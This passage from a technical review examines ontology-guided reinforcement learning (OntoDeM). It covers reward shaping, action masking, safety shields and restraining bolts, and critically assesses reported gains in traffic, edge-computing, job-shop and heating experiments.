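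$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total shaping reward depends only on where the agent starts, so every optimal Q-value in a state shifts by the same amount, $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. If Keep is worth 12, Switch is worth 15 and the state's potential $\Phi(s)$ is 5, the new values are 7 and 10, and Switch is still better.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. For any bonus that isn't potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and original rewards for which the bonus makes a different policy optimal. Such a bonus may leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment, but only a potential-based bonus is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment.

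According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), when there is no discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop of states must add up to zero. The efficiency rate fails this test. Suppose the total waiting time of some ordinary cars rises from 10 to 20 seconds and then falls back to 10. The bonuses are $-10/10 = -1$ and $+10/20 = +0.5$, which add up to −0.5. If the program counts only the size of changes, the sum is +1.5, and the controller gets extra reward by letting queues grow and shrink.

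The state-similarity reward with a fixed reference also fails, because an agent that stays in the reference state receives a reward of 1 at every step. Using the similarity as a potential easily fixes this. Without discounting, the agent then receives $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$ for going from a queue of 20 to the stored queue of 4, and $-0.94$ for going back. It gets an early signal that it is recovering, but no reward for staying where it is.

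Potentials can also be used with reward machines. In Ghanadbashi's factory example, the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it moves from one state of the reward machine to the next, so a full round trip gives a positive total. This is reasonable if a round trip corresponds to a finished order. If the agent can move back and forth without finishing anything, a potential for each reward-machine state would be safer, because each step back would take away the reward gained by the step forward.

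The theorem also shows that OntoDeM uses reward augmentation for two conflicting purposes. Ghanadbashi introduces it as a way to give more frequent feedback, which should not change the optimal policy. But the traffic controller is also supposed to put an ambulance ahead of ordinary cars even when this increases total waiting time, which is a different goal that no potential-based bonus can produce. Engineers should therefore use a potential-based bonus to speed up learning, but change the main reward function, and say so, if they want to change the goal.

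Even a safe bonus can slow learning. Grześ and Kudenko (2008) found that shaping based on a flawed plan made an agent perform worse during learning, in some cases worse than an agent with no domain knowledge. An ontology with a wrong rule could have the same effect, although the agent could still find the optimal policy with enough exploration.

### Are the goals new?

Ghanadbashi and Golpayegani (2022) present an earlier version of the goal-creation method in *Using ontology to guide reinforcement learning agents in unseen situations*. They argue that designers can't know every goal in advance when the environment keeps changing, and that existing learning and reasoning methods can't help agents set new goals. They claim that their model lets agents create goals for unseen situations in real time.

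One objection is that engineers wrote everything the agent builds these goals from. They wrote the goal set, chose the function $V$, marked properties as good or bad, and decided how to combine the rewards. On this view, the agent only selects among options that engineers defined, even if there are many of them.

The objection is correct for the goal set, since an engineer can list all the goals before the agent starts. It is weaker for rewards that the agent derives from labelled properties. Three labelled properties, used alone or together, give seven combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Inheritance adds more. If the ontology marks waiting time as bad for all vehicles and an engineer later adds a class for vans that carry donor organs, the agent can derive the goal of keeping those vans' waits short, although nobody wrote that goal down. People form many of their goals in much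 the same way, by applying a general aim to a new case.

The agent can't, however, derive a standard of value that the ontology lacks. If engineers have labelled only waiting times, the controller can't infer a goal of reducing noise outside a hospital. The state-similarity reward, which OntoDeM uses when nothing else fits, can produce only one type of goal, which is to return to an earlier state. It is more accurate to say that OntoDeM finds new applications for its engineers' goals than that it creates new goals. For a traffic controller this may well be preferable, because the people responsible for the junction can check the list of labelled properties before they switch the controller on.

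## Can the symbolic layer keep an agent from forbidden actions?

Rewards shape what an agent learns, but a badly trained agent can still choose an action that its designers wanted to rule out. Action masking removes such actions before the policy chooses. In OntoDeM, the ontology supplies the constraints, which Ghanadbashi writes as

$$H = (H^+, H^-)$$

where $H^+$ contains the consequences that must hold in every state and $H^-$ those that must never hold. At the junction, $H^-$ would include green lights for two conflicting directions at once.

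### Masking step by step

A traffic-light controller could give green lights to individual movements instead of choosing between Keep and Switch. While cars from the south are driving straight across on green, it can change nothing, or it can add a green light for cars from the north going straight, cars from the north turning left, or the eastern road.

The program derives what would be true after each of the four actions. If cars from the north turned left, they would cross the path of cars from the south. The ontology lists these movements as conflicting, so the program removes the left-turn action. It removes the green light for the eastern road for the same reason, and the other two actions remain.

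If $m(s,a)$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the new policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,m(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,m(s,a')}$$

Suppose the policy gave the four actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The two permitted actions have 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.3, so after rescaling "change nothing" gets 0.33 and the green light for northern cars going straight gets 0.67. A DQN controller has no probabilities to rescale, so it takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value. Its training must apply the mask too, because DQN learns partly from the highest Q-value in the next state, which could otherwise belong to a forbidden action.

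The mask works correctly only if the list of conflicts is accurate. Where people drive on the right, a left turn crosses oncoming traffic, but in Dublin, where they drive on the left, a right turn does. If engineers copied the list from one country to the other, the mask would block a harmless turn and allow a dangerous one.

### Prioritization only reorders the choices

In OntoDeM's action prioritization, the policy first selects a set of actions. The program then ranks them by requirements that engineers have written and takes the highest-ranked one. In Ghanadbashi's example, the controller prioritizes safe pedestrian crossings over vehicle flow when many people are on foot. But if every action in the set endangers pedestrians, the agent still takes one.

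Ranking suits preferences, such as letting an ambulance go first, and a mask suits prohibitions. A controller that uses both should rank only the actions that pass the mask. Switch should have to pass the mask even when the ambulance rule derives it, because that rule doesn't check whether someone is still crossing the road.

### What an agent learns behind a mask

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studies how masking affects training. A policy network usually gives each action a score, which softmax turns into a probability. To mask an action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25, and masking one raises the others to about 0.33.

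Training adjusts the scores along a gradient, which measures how a small change in each score would affect the return. Huang and Ontañón proved that the gradient computed through the mask is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, so standard algorithms still work. The gradient for the masked action's score is zero.

They compared masking with penalties for invalid actions in a small strategy game, where the agent commands a worker that harvests resources. On the largest map, the agent has to pick one of 576 squares, and usually only two contain a unit that it can command. A random choice is therefore valid about 0.35 per cent of the time. The table shows average returns over four training runs, using the best of four penalty settings for each map:

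| Map | Penalty | Mask | Trained with mask, then mask removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, agents trained with penalties hardly ever found a reward. Even on the smallest map, a heavy penalty of 1 per invalid action reduced the return to 0, apparently because it discouraged exploration.

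The last column matters more for safety. Without its mask, the agent on the largest map chose an invalid unit about 150 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. The masked scores had a gradient of zero, so training did not directly lower them. A junction controller trained this way may never have shown conflicting green lights and still have no tendency to avoid them. The mask therefore has to keep running after training, because the network itself has not learned the rule.

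### When no action is left

Keep is ruled out when the current phase has reached its maximum length, and Switch is ruled out while a pedestrian is still on the crossing. If both happen at once, OntoDeM's printed algorithm returns an empty set and has no step for handling it, and the formula for the new policy divides by zero. An implementation that instead replaces the scores of forbidden actions with $-10^8$ may fail without an error message, because all the scores are then equal and softmax picks a forbidden action at random.

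Engineers have to decide in advance what the agent does when the constraints forbid every action. They could rank the constraints, so that protecting the pedestrian overrides the limit on phase length, or they could reserve an action that no constraint excludes, such as turning all the lights red. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a state "stuck" if it is not itself unsafe but the safety filter permits no action there. The paper can't give a lower bound on safety from such states, so its bound for the whole system assumes that the agent never enters one.

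### Planning ahead with a shield

A mask that checks only the next state can lead the agent into a dead end. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a 100-litre water tank to show the need to plan ahead. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and up to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

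When the tank contains 97 litres, a one-step mask would allow the agent to open the valve, because the tank could contain at most 99 litres one second later. But the agent would not yet be allowed to close the valve at that point, and leaving it open could make the tank overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues prevent this with a shield, a program they compute before training from a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification is written in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events, and the abstraction is a coarse description of everything the environment might do. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and compute the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to another state in $W$. For the tank, it forbids opening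 the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres and the specification requires a level below 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the abstraction is correct, the agent never violates the specification, even during training. They also prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action and blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation under the abstraction. But if a pressure surge raises the inflow to 3 litres per second, a tank at 93 litres could reach 102 in three seconds. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent.

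A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a policy that has finished training. During training, designers can either penalize the rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

In a test on Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent never broke this rule, and its score was about the same as without a shield. Training can't weaken a shield the way it weakened BlendRL's rule about low oxygen.

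### Encouraging good behaviour with a restraining bolt

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) named their method, the restraining bolt, after a *Star Wars* device that restricts what a droid can do. The method suits cases where the authority that sets the rules observes different things from the agent. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The authority wants each guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. The robot can't recognize guests or tell their ages, but the bolt has that information.

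Like a reward machine, the bolt tracks how much of the rule the robot has fulfilled and passes this state to the robot. It gives an extra reward when the robot satisfies the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn an optimal policy for the combined rewards without observing the guests' ages itself. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute.

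An optimal policy for the combined rewards may still break the rule. If a delivery is worth 10 and the bolt gives 5 for compliance, a robot that has time to reach only the beer gets more reward by serving it to a teenager than by complying. Raising the bolt's reward to 50 would make compliance the better choice, but a robot that had learned badly could still serve the beer. De Giacomo and colleagues say they don't guarantee compliance, even after training. To verify a finished policy, engineers would need a model of how the robot's actions affect what the bolt observes, which the method doesn't require during learning.

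### Shields with probabilities

A program may be unsure whether an action is safe. Probabilistic logic shields, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiply each action's probability by its estimated probability of being safe:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Despite its name, the shield makes unsafe actions less likely without ruling them out. Suppose the policy gives Switch a probability of 0.8 and Keep 0.2, while the shield estimates that Switch is safe with probability 0.1 and Keep with 0.99. The controller still chooses Switch 29 per cent of the time. To prohibit unsafe actions, an engineer has to add a cut-off, for instance by masking every action whose estimated probability of being safe is below 0.99.

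The original method usually looks only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends it to options, behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. An option's safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, so ten steps that are each 99 per cent safe make an option that is about 90 per cent safe. A separate network learns to estimate the option's safety from experience, and the agent needs no model of the environment.

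They tested the method in a simulated city where a military zone is always off limits and pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. When the network learned alongside the policy, the agent committed 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent using the same options, and 83 per cent fewer than one that learned under a constraint on violations. When the network had learned beforehand, violations were close to zero. However, the network needs experience to learn from, and a car gathering it on real streets could hit someone. They also assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors.

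*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) removes the assumption that someone supplies the symbols. In its Sudoku example, the agent receives an image of the grid, and the action "write 1 here" has the precondition that no conflicting cell contains a 1. A network assigns probabilities to possible descriptions of the grid, and a logical structure gives zero probability to any description that breaks the domain's constraints, such as one with two numbers in the same cell. The program takes the most likely description, checks each action's precondition against it and masks the actions that fail. The network learns from whether the agent's actions led to violations, so nobody has to label every cell.

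In tests on four domains, the method learned faster than the alternatives and substantially reduced violations during training. It didn't eliminate violations, and it needs some to learn from. The logical structure ensures only that a description is consistent, and a grid with a 7 misread as a 1 may be consistent and still lead to the wrong mask. Because the program uses only the most likely description, it treats a reading with a probability of 0.55 the same as one with 0.99.

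### A guarantee about symbols

A mask that checks the symbol "crossing clear" protects pedestrians only if the symbol is accurate. Suppose that in 10 per cent of a controller's decisions, a pedestrian is still in the way of the cars that Switch would release. If the sensors miss the pedestrian in 2 per cent of those cases, the mask wrongly permits Switch about twice in every 1,000 decisions, or about 35 times a day at one decision every five seconds. Each error is dangerous only if the policy then chooses Switch, but Huang and Ontañón's results suggest that an agent trained with a mask may have learned little about avoiding Switch in such cases.

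A second sensor with the same error rate would reduce the figure to less than one a day if the errors were independent. Fog or a parked lorry could block both sensors at once, so engineers would have to measure how often both fail together.

Proving the mask's logic more carefully would not change these numbers. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces shielding back to games with perfect information, where the shield knows the true state. The Seaquest test met this condition because the shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of divers from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

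Newer methods include perception errors in the guarantee. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses data to estimate a range of possible error rates. If the true rates lie within this range, any action the shield allows has at least a chosen probability of being one that a shield with perfect perception would also allow. The guarantee for a whole run covers a limited number of steps and can weaken quickly as that number grows. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 0.999 and these bounds multiply, the guaranteed probability of a safe hour at the junction (720 steps) is only $0.999^{720} \approx 0.49$, though the true probability may be much higher.

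### Unknown does not mean false

In the edge-computing study, Ghanadbashi's rules mask unavailable servers. Suppose six of ten servers have reported that they are available, one has reported that it is unavailable, and three haven't reported. Under OWL's open-world assumption, the status of those three is unknown. Nine servers remain if the program masks only those known to be unavailable, but six remain if it keeps only those known to be available. OntoDeM's algorithm keeps actions that "satisfy" the constraints, which could mean either approach.

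Engineers therefore need an explicit policy for unknowns, based on how much harm a mistake would do. Trying a silent server wastes only a little time, so the agent can try it when the others are busy. A controller should release cars only if it has positive evidence that the crossing is clear. If the sensor fails, this policy masks Switch until someone repairs the sensor, so the controller also needs the fallback for dead ends. Engineers also need a policy for old facts, because OWL has no built-in way to make a statement such as "server 4 is available" expire.

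OWL can also surprise people who try to write a prohibition in it. Suppose an engineer states that a junction has at most one green approach, and the data list both the northern and eastern approaches as green. Because OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing, a reasoner will infer that north and east are the same approach rather than report a violation, unless someone has stated that they are different. Engineers can instead check such rules with SHACL, a standard language for validating RDF data, which can also report a missing status as an error.

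### Which constraints can engineers rely on?

The answer depends largely on what a constraint refers to:

| Constraint at the junction | What the symbolic layer can do | What engineers can check in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting movements never have green together | Enforce it with a mask | Every combination of lights |
| Every green phase lasts at least ten seconds | Enforce it with a shield | Every sequence that the abstraction allows |
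| Cars never get green while someone is crossing | Enforce it for people whom the sensors detect | The logic, but the sensors' miss rate needs measurements on the street |
| An ambulance never waits more than 30 seconds | Encourage it with priorities and rewards | Whether any controller could guarantee it |

The ban on conflicting green lights is the easiest to enforce because it concerns the controller's own commands, so the only sensors needed are those that check that the lamps match the commands. With eight movements, each either red or green, there are only 256 combinations, and a program can check all of them against a list approved by a traffic engineer.

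The controller can't guarantee the limit on the ambulance's wait, however, because it can't move a broken-down lorry out of the ambulance's lane. If the abstraction includes breakdowns, the shield computation will show before deployment that no controller can guarantee this limit. Engineers could then replace it with a requirement that depends only on the lights, such as giving the ambulance's road a green light within 20 seconds of detecting the ambulance.

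## Does an ontology make the agent perform better?

In most of Ghanadbashi's experiments, learning algorithms did better with OntoDeM than without it. The experiments simulated traffic, edge computing, job shops and heating, usually with ten runs per setting. But the gains varied greatly, and their cause was often unclear.

The results date from 2021 to 2024. *An ontology-based intelligent traffic signal control model*, presented in 2021, reported shorter waits with three learning algorithms. Guo, Ghanadbashi and colleagues followed with a version for city traffic in *Urban Traffic Signal Control at the Edge* (2023). The baselines were already old, since DQN dates from 2013 and TRPO, the job-shop baseline, from 2015.

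### Traffic

The first traffic study used a grid of 16 junctions. Ghanadbashi added OntoDeM to DQN and to two simpler algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning estimates future rewards by assuming that the agent will take the best next action, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes.

The table shows how much OntoDeM reduced the average waiting time of ambulances. A negative number means they waited longer. "Low" means three special vehicles (ambulances, fuel trucks or trailers) every two minutes, and "high" means five.

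| Roads with special vehicles | Frequency | Q-learning | SARSA | DQN |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parallel | Low | 1% | 96% | 98% |
| Parallel | High | 45% | 60% | 79% |
| Intersecting | Low | −12% | 82% | 52% |
| Intersecting | High | 53% | 78% | −37% |
| Random | Low | 67% | 92% | 95% |
| Random | High | 35% | 91% | 91% |

The contrast between 1 and 96 per cent in the first row may reflect the baselines more than the ontology. The ambulance rule derives Switch directly, so it should produce similar waits whichever algorithm it overrides. Suppose ambulances wait 10 seconds with the rule. If they wait 10.1 seconds under plain Q-learning and 250 under plain SARSA, the reductions are 1 and 96 per cent, so a large percentage can result from a very bad baseline.

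Chance also affects the results. At the low frequency, a simulation of 1,000 seconds has about 25 special vehicles, or about eight ambulances if the three types are equally common, so one ambulance stuck in a queue can noticeably change the average wait. When Ghanadbashi combined missing data with special vehicles on random roads, ambulance waits fell by 64 per cent with DQN, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Across all vehicle types and settings with special vehicles, waits increased in 5 of 72 comparisons. The largest increase was 82 per cent, for trailers with Q-learning.

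The second study simulated about one square kilometre of central Dublin with 29 sets of traffic lights and nearly 1,500 vehicles. DQN was the only baseline. These are the average waiting times for all vehicles:

| Problem | DQN | With OntoDeM | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of the waiting times missing | 135.2 s | 117.3 s | 13% |
| Half of the waiting times inaccurate | 130.8 s | 111.9 s | 14% |
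| Special vehicles | 130.0 s | 118.0 s | 9% |
| Road closure | 140.7 s | 122.8 s | 13% |

Travel times fell by 4 to 5 per cent, and about 2 per cent more vehicles finished their trips. Ambulances waited about 11 per cent less, only slightly better than the 9 per cent reduction for traffic as a whole, and trailers did not benefit. Ghanadbashi takes the Dublin results as evidence that OntoDeM scales to larger networks. However, most of the percentage gains are much smaller than on the grid, and the two studies used different combinations of methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

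According to the thesis, all the differences in waiting time, travel time, delay and finished trips are statistically significant, but there are two reasons for caution. The averages cover more than 300 training runs, and if these are successive runs of one learner, they aren't independent, which the test requires them to be. Also, the four p-values for the road closure are identical to those for missing waiting times to six decimal places, which is probably a copying error because the underlying measurements differ.

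Neither study compares its agent with a controller that doesn't learn. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) does, using both fixed timings and lights that respond to detected vehicles. Such a comparison would be especially useful here because an ordinary controller could also follow the ambulance rule.

### Edge computing

In the edge-computing study, users sent tasks to ten servers. Ghanadbashi tested nine settings, combining three numbers of users (10, 25 or 50) with three shares of urgent tasks. The baseline was DDPG, a deep learning algorithm designed for continuous actions. The ranges below cover the three shares of urgent tasks, and the last column counts the settings with a significant difference.

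| What the ontology masked | Processed tasks | Failed tasks | Significant (processed / failed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Details of the user's device | +7 to +8% | −3 to −8% | 9 / 3 |
| Card numbers at free servers | +4 to +13% | −3 to −9% | 1 / 1 |
| Servers too far away | +14 to +18% | −29 to −32% | 9 / 9 |
| Full servers | +7 to +9% | −69 to −77% | 9 / 9 |

Masking actions clearly helped more than masking observations. A task sent to a full server may fail, so blocking that choice removes a cause of failure that DDPG would otherwise have to discover. But checking whether a server is full takes one line of ordinary code, and comparing the ontology against a baseline with that line would be a fairer test.

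Ghanadbashi also tested rules that set priorities. One rule favoured servers in the same security group as the user, and the number of tasks processed in line with the security requirement rose by 78 to 84 per cent. This mainly confirms that the program followed the rule, since the rule and the measure concern the same thing. Another rule put the most urgent tasks first. It reduced failures by about a third overall. But in the setting with the most urgent tasks, failures rose by 33 per cent in the next most urgent class, since giving some tasks priority makes others wait when servers are limited.

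### Job shops and the 1 per cent error

Ghanadbashi and colleagues tested augmentation in the 2023 job-shop study with eight machines. The load was either light, with three new orders per time step, or heavy, with six. The only baseline was TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. They trained for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and reported ten runs per setting. On average, machine utilisation rose by 17 per cent and the number of processed orders by 25 per cent.

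| Corrupted reading | Load | Utilisation | Processed orders |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Capacity, 0.5% of full machines | Light | +8% | +11% |
| Capacity, 0.5% of full machines | Heavy | +19% | +21% |
| Capacity, 1% of full machines | Light | +12% | +17% |
| Capacity, 1% of full machines | Heavy | +36% | +40% |
| Status of four machines | Light | +10% | +17% |
| Status of four machines | Heavy | +6% | +12% |
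| Working time of two machines | Light | +23% | +35% |
| Working time of two machines | Heavy | +24% | +41% |

The 2023 study has no significance tests. The thesis adds them for capacity and working time, and every difference is significant, but it doesn't test status. For the gains of 36 and 40 per cent, p is 0.000011. This is the smallest value an exact two-sided Mann–Whitney test can give with ten runs on each side, which means every run with OntoDeM beat every run without it. These gains are therefore unlikely to be due to lucky random seeds.

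It is still surprising that such a rare error could matter so much. Even if all eight machines were always full and their errors were independent, the agent would see at least one false "free" in only

$$1-0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

of its decisions. If each of these decisions wasted one decision's worth of output, eliminating the errors would raise output by $0.077/0.923$, or about 8 per cent. For a gain of 40 per cent, each error would have to waste nearly four decisions' worth. This could happen if an order sent to a full machine blocks the orders behind it. If the machines are full less often, each error would have to do even more damage.

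Under a heavy load, doubling the error rate nearly doubled both gains, which suggests that the errors matter. But the printed capacity rule can't correct these errors, so the program may contain a further rule, or the extra calculation may help TRPO in some other way. All the scenarios include noise, so running plain TRPO on clean data would be informative. If it processes only 8 per cent more orders than it does with noise, removing the noise can't explain a gain of 40 per cent.

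The working-time results have a different problem. Ghanadbashi and colleagues calculate utilisation from working time and also use it as the reward. If the program puts the inferred working time into this formula, an overestimate raises the reported utilisation without any machine doing more work. The number of processed orders avoids this problem, so its average gain of 38 per cent is better evidence, though part of that gain may come from repairing a corrupted reward rather than improving the agent's observation.

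The status rule had the smallest average effect. As printed, it treats a repaired machine as broken until the machine starts another order. A scheduler that avoids broken machines might never give the repaired machine another order, which could explain why the rule helped less.

Ghanadbashi tested adaptive reward definition in a second factory with 16 machines. Failed orders fell by 54 per cent on average and waiting times by 9 per cent, while processed orders rose by 12 per cent. All these differences were significant. However, orders fail when they miss their due dates, and the baseline always took the newest order from the source queue. OntoDeM replaced this rule with a learner rewarded for handling due dates well, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ontology from the effects of learning and of considering due dates. A simple baseline that always took the order with the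 earliest due date would separate some of these effects.

The version in which three learners vote processed 17 per cent more orders than the baseline, but failed orders fell by only 32 per cent and waiting times by 1 per cent. Ghanadbashi suggests that the learners' goals conflict and that simple voting doesn't balance them.

### Heating

The heating experiments used a controller that had trained for 1,000 episodes without noise. Ghanadbashi then gave it noisy temperature data and measured how much time the temperature spent outside the desired range, as well as the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the middle of that range.

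With PPO, the error fell by 31 per cent and the time outside the range by 6 per cent, although the drop in time was not significant at the lower noise level (p = 0.87). With DDPG, the error fell by only 3 per cent, and the time outside the range rose by 5 per cent, a significant increase in all four settings. In a second study, the controllers trained on noisy data for five short episodes before the test. OntoDeM then reduced the error by 64 per cent with PPO and 52 per cent with DDPG, and both controllers spent less time outside the range.

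These gains are hard to explain because the thesis reports noise in only 0.02 and 0.05 per cent of the data. At the higher level, one reading in 2,000 is wrong, or about four a year if readings are hourly. Repairing so few readings would probably not reduce the error by a third or more. The results are less surprising if the figures are proportions, meaning 2 and 5 per cent.

### Three possible causes of a gain

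An ontology may give the learner new information or an expert's knowledge of how to combine data the learner already has. Its symbolic structure may also help, for instance through inheritance.

The job-shop gains from augmentation can't come from new information, because the agent's state already contained the buffer counts and the times of the last failure and last process start, which the status rule uses. The traffic controller also already received the duration of the current phase. But the ontology does add new information when it assigns ambulances a high importance.

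Expert knowledge more plausibly explains the gain in the job shop. TRPO had 100,000 steps to discover the calculation that the capacity rule provides from the start. If this is the main benefit, the gain should shrink with longer training as TRPO learns the calculation on its own, whereas a gain from new information should persist because training can't recover information that the observations don't contain.

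Symbolic structure can improve performance in OntoDeM only if it changes what the agent receives or does. A few lines of code could calculate the capacity rule's result, and the network would learn in the same way. Inheritance could make a difference by covering a case that the code had missed, but the experiments don't test this because Ghanadbashi defined the special vehicles in advance.

### Comparisons that could separate them

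Four comparisons would help to identify the cause:

| Comparison | What the result could show |
|---|---|
| A learner with memory | If it closes the gap, past observations already contained what the ontology inferred |
| The same rules as ordinary input features | If performance is equal, the ontology format isn't responsible for the gain |
| An ontology with scrambled relations | If the gain remains, the content of those relations isn't responsible |
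| Both agents on clean data | If OntoDeM still does better, repairing noise isn't the whole explanation |

A researcher could scramble the ontology by assigning each machine's inferred capacity to a different machine. The learner would receive the same number of inputs with similar values, but the relations would be wrong.

Ghanadbashi's baselines don't include a learner with memory or the same rules without an ontology. The heating study contains something close to a scrambled ontology, apparently by accident. One version groups temperatures by part of the day. The other groups them by working day, and that grouping hardly helps to predict them. Yet in the first PPO study at the higher noise level, both versions reduced the error by 38 per cent and raised the reward by 20 per cent. Most of the benefit probably came from replacing a bad reading with any reasonable average, which doesn't require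 an ontology.

The content of the concepts can matter a great deal in other designs, as it did for GRAIL in Kangaroo.

*AutoOntologyBench* (2026) comes closer to comparing the same knowledge in different forms, though it studies language-model agents that build and use the knowledge themselves. The agents used retrieved text, rules in the domain's own language, an ontology, or an ontology plus retrieved text. Ontology plus text had the highest overall success rate, 3.2 to 7.6 percentage points above text alone, depending on the model. But rules in the domain's own language were best for policy tasks and web interfaces, and text alone for household tasks. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, an ontology will be a poor choice in domains where executable rules already exist.

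### Evidence from other researchers

Wardenga, Kovriguina and colleagues (2023) ran an independent test with a reinforcement learner in *Knowledge Graph Injection for Reinforcement Learning*. They used seven tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent may have to find a key, open a door or avoid lava. Their ontology describes objects, colours, locations and actions. A program uses it to build a knowledge graph of each grid, which is a network of triples.

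The network receives these triples as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The embedding method, TransE, chooses the numbers so that for a triple with head $h$, relation $r$ and tail $t$,

$$h+r\approx t$$

At each step, the program finds the agent's cell in the graph. It retrieves either the entities with the most similar embeddings or those on a random walk through the graph, and adds their embeddings to the observation. This can link a yellow key to a yellow door through their colour.

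On average over ten random seeds per task, agents with the graph needed half as many training steps as plain DQN to reach the highest reward, and about a third as many on the three hardest tasks. Wardenga and colleagues had tuned the training settings for plain DQN and reused them for their own method, so the comparison, if anything, favoured plain DQN.

The gain could still come from the extra information in the graph. A MiniGrid agent normally sees only part of the grid, whereas the graph describes all of it. Because retrieval starts from the agent's cell, the embeddings can also reveal where the agent is. A comparison with a DQN agent that receives its coordinates and the full grid as ordinary numbers would show how much of the gain depends on the graph format. The study therefore supports giving agents relevant knowledge about their environment, but not necessarily as an ontology.

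More recent work has tested ontologies with language-model agents. *OntoAct* (2026) compares an ontology-based agent with six others in a game environment called Mars. In the default world, it averaged 12.1 points over five seeds, against 10.1 for ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. This difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.2 because ReAct's scores varied so much. In a world with altered terrain, OntoAct averaged 12.3 and the best alternative 12.2, though OntoAct's scores were more consistent.

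*EvoOntology* (2026) reports clearer gains for agents that analyse data. On the benchmark DDR-Bench, an ontology built by another agent raised the average score by 12.3 percentage points, and revising the ontology added another 7.7. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, the gains were 5.1 and 3.7 points. The gains from revision suggest that the quality of an ontology matters. But these agents don't learn a control policy from rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about systems such as OntoDeM.

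### The cost of reasoning and maintenance

Ghanadbashi estimates that the computation needed for forward chaining is $O(l)$, so it grows in proportion to the number of rules $l$. But it also depends on how many things each rule compares. The ambulance rule refers to two vehicles on different roads. With 40 vehicles near a junction, an engine that tries every ordered pair checks $40 \times 39 = 1{,}560$ combinations, and with 80 vehicles it checks 6,320. If only one of the 40 vehicles is an ambulance, an engine that looks for ambulances first has just 39 pairs to check.

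The experiments ran on laptop-class processors with 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory, so the method doesn't need unusual hardware. The evaluation doesn't measure time per decision, though. A traffic controller that acts every five seconds probably has time for some reasoning, but an edge server handling urgent medical tasks may have only milliseconds. A real system also can't pause while the inference engine finishes, as a simulator can.

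The time people spend on an ontology may be a bigger drawback than the computing it requires. Ghanadbashi acknowledges that ontologies take expertise and effort to build, that experts have to keep them up to date, and that missing or wrong rules can lead to bad decisions. She leaves two relevant studies to future work: combining all of OntoDeM's methods in one scenario, and measuring how the quality of the ontology affects performance. For the second, researchers could remove or corrupt a growing share of the rules in the existing job-shop program and find the point at which plain TRPO does better.

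## What can a person learn about the agent from its symbols?

Suppose an ambulance is waiting at a red light on the northern approach, the controller chooses Switch, and a traffic engineer asks why. The answer the engineer can get depends on whether the symbols label the network's input, define its goal or reward, describe its behaviour after training, or make up the policy itself.

Ghanadbashi's table of case studies lists only performance measures, so the evidence about how well people can understand the agent comes from other designs, mostly for video games and mobile-phone networks.

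### Symbols in the input

When OntoDeM labels the input of a DQN controller, the engineer can read in the log that an ambulance was stationary at the red light and that the controller chose Switch. To find out whether the ambulance was the reason, she still has to rerun the situation without it. This test looks for a counterfactual explanation, which identifies what would have to change in the input for the action to change. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on explaining reinforcement learning. Named inputs make them easier to apply, because editing one entry takes much less work than removing an ambulance from a camera image without disturbing anything else.

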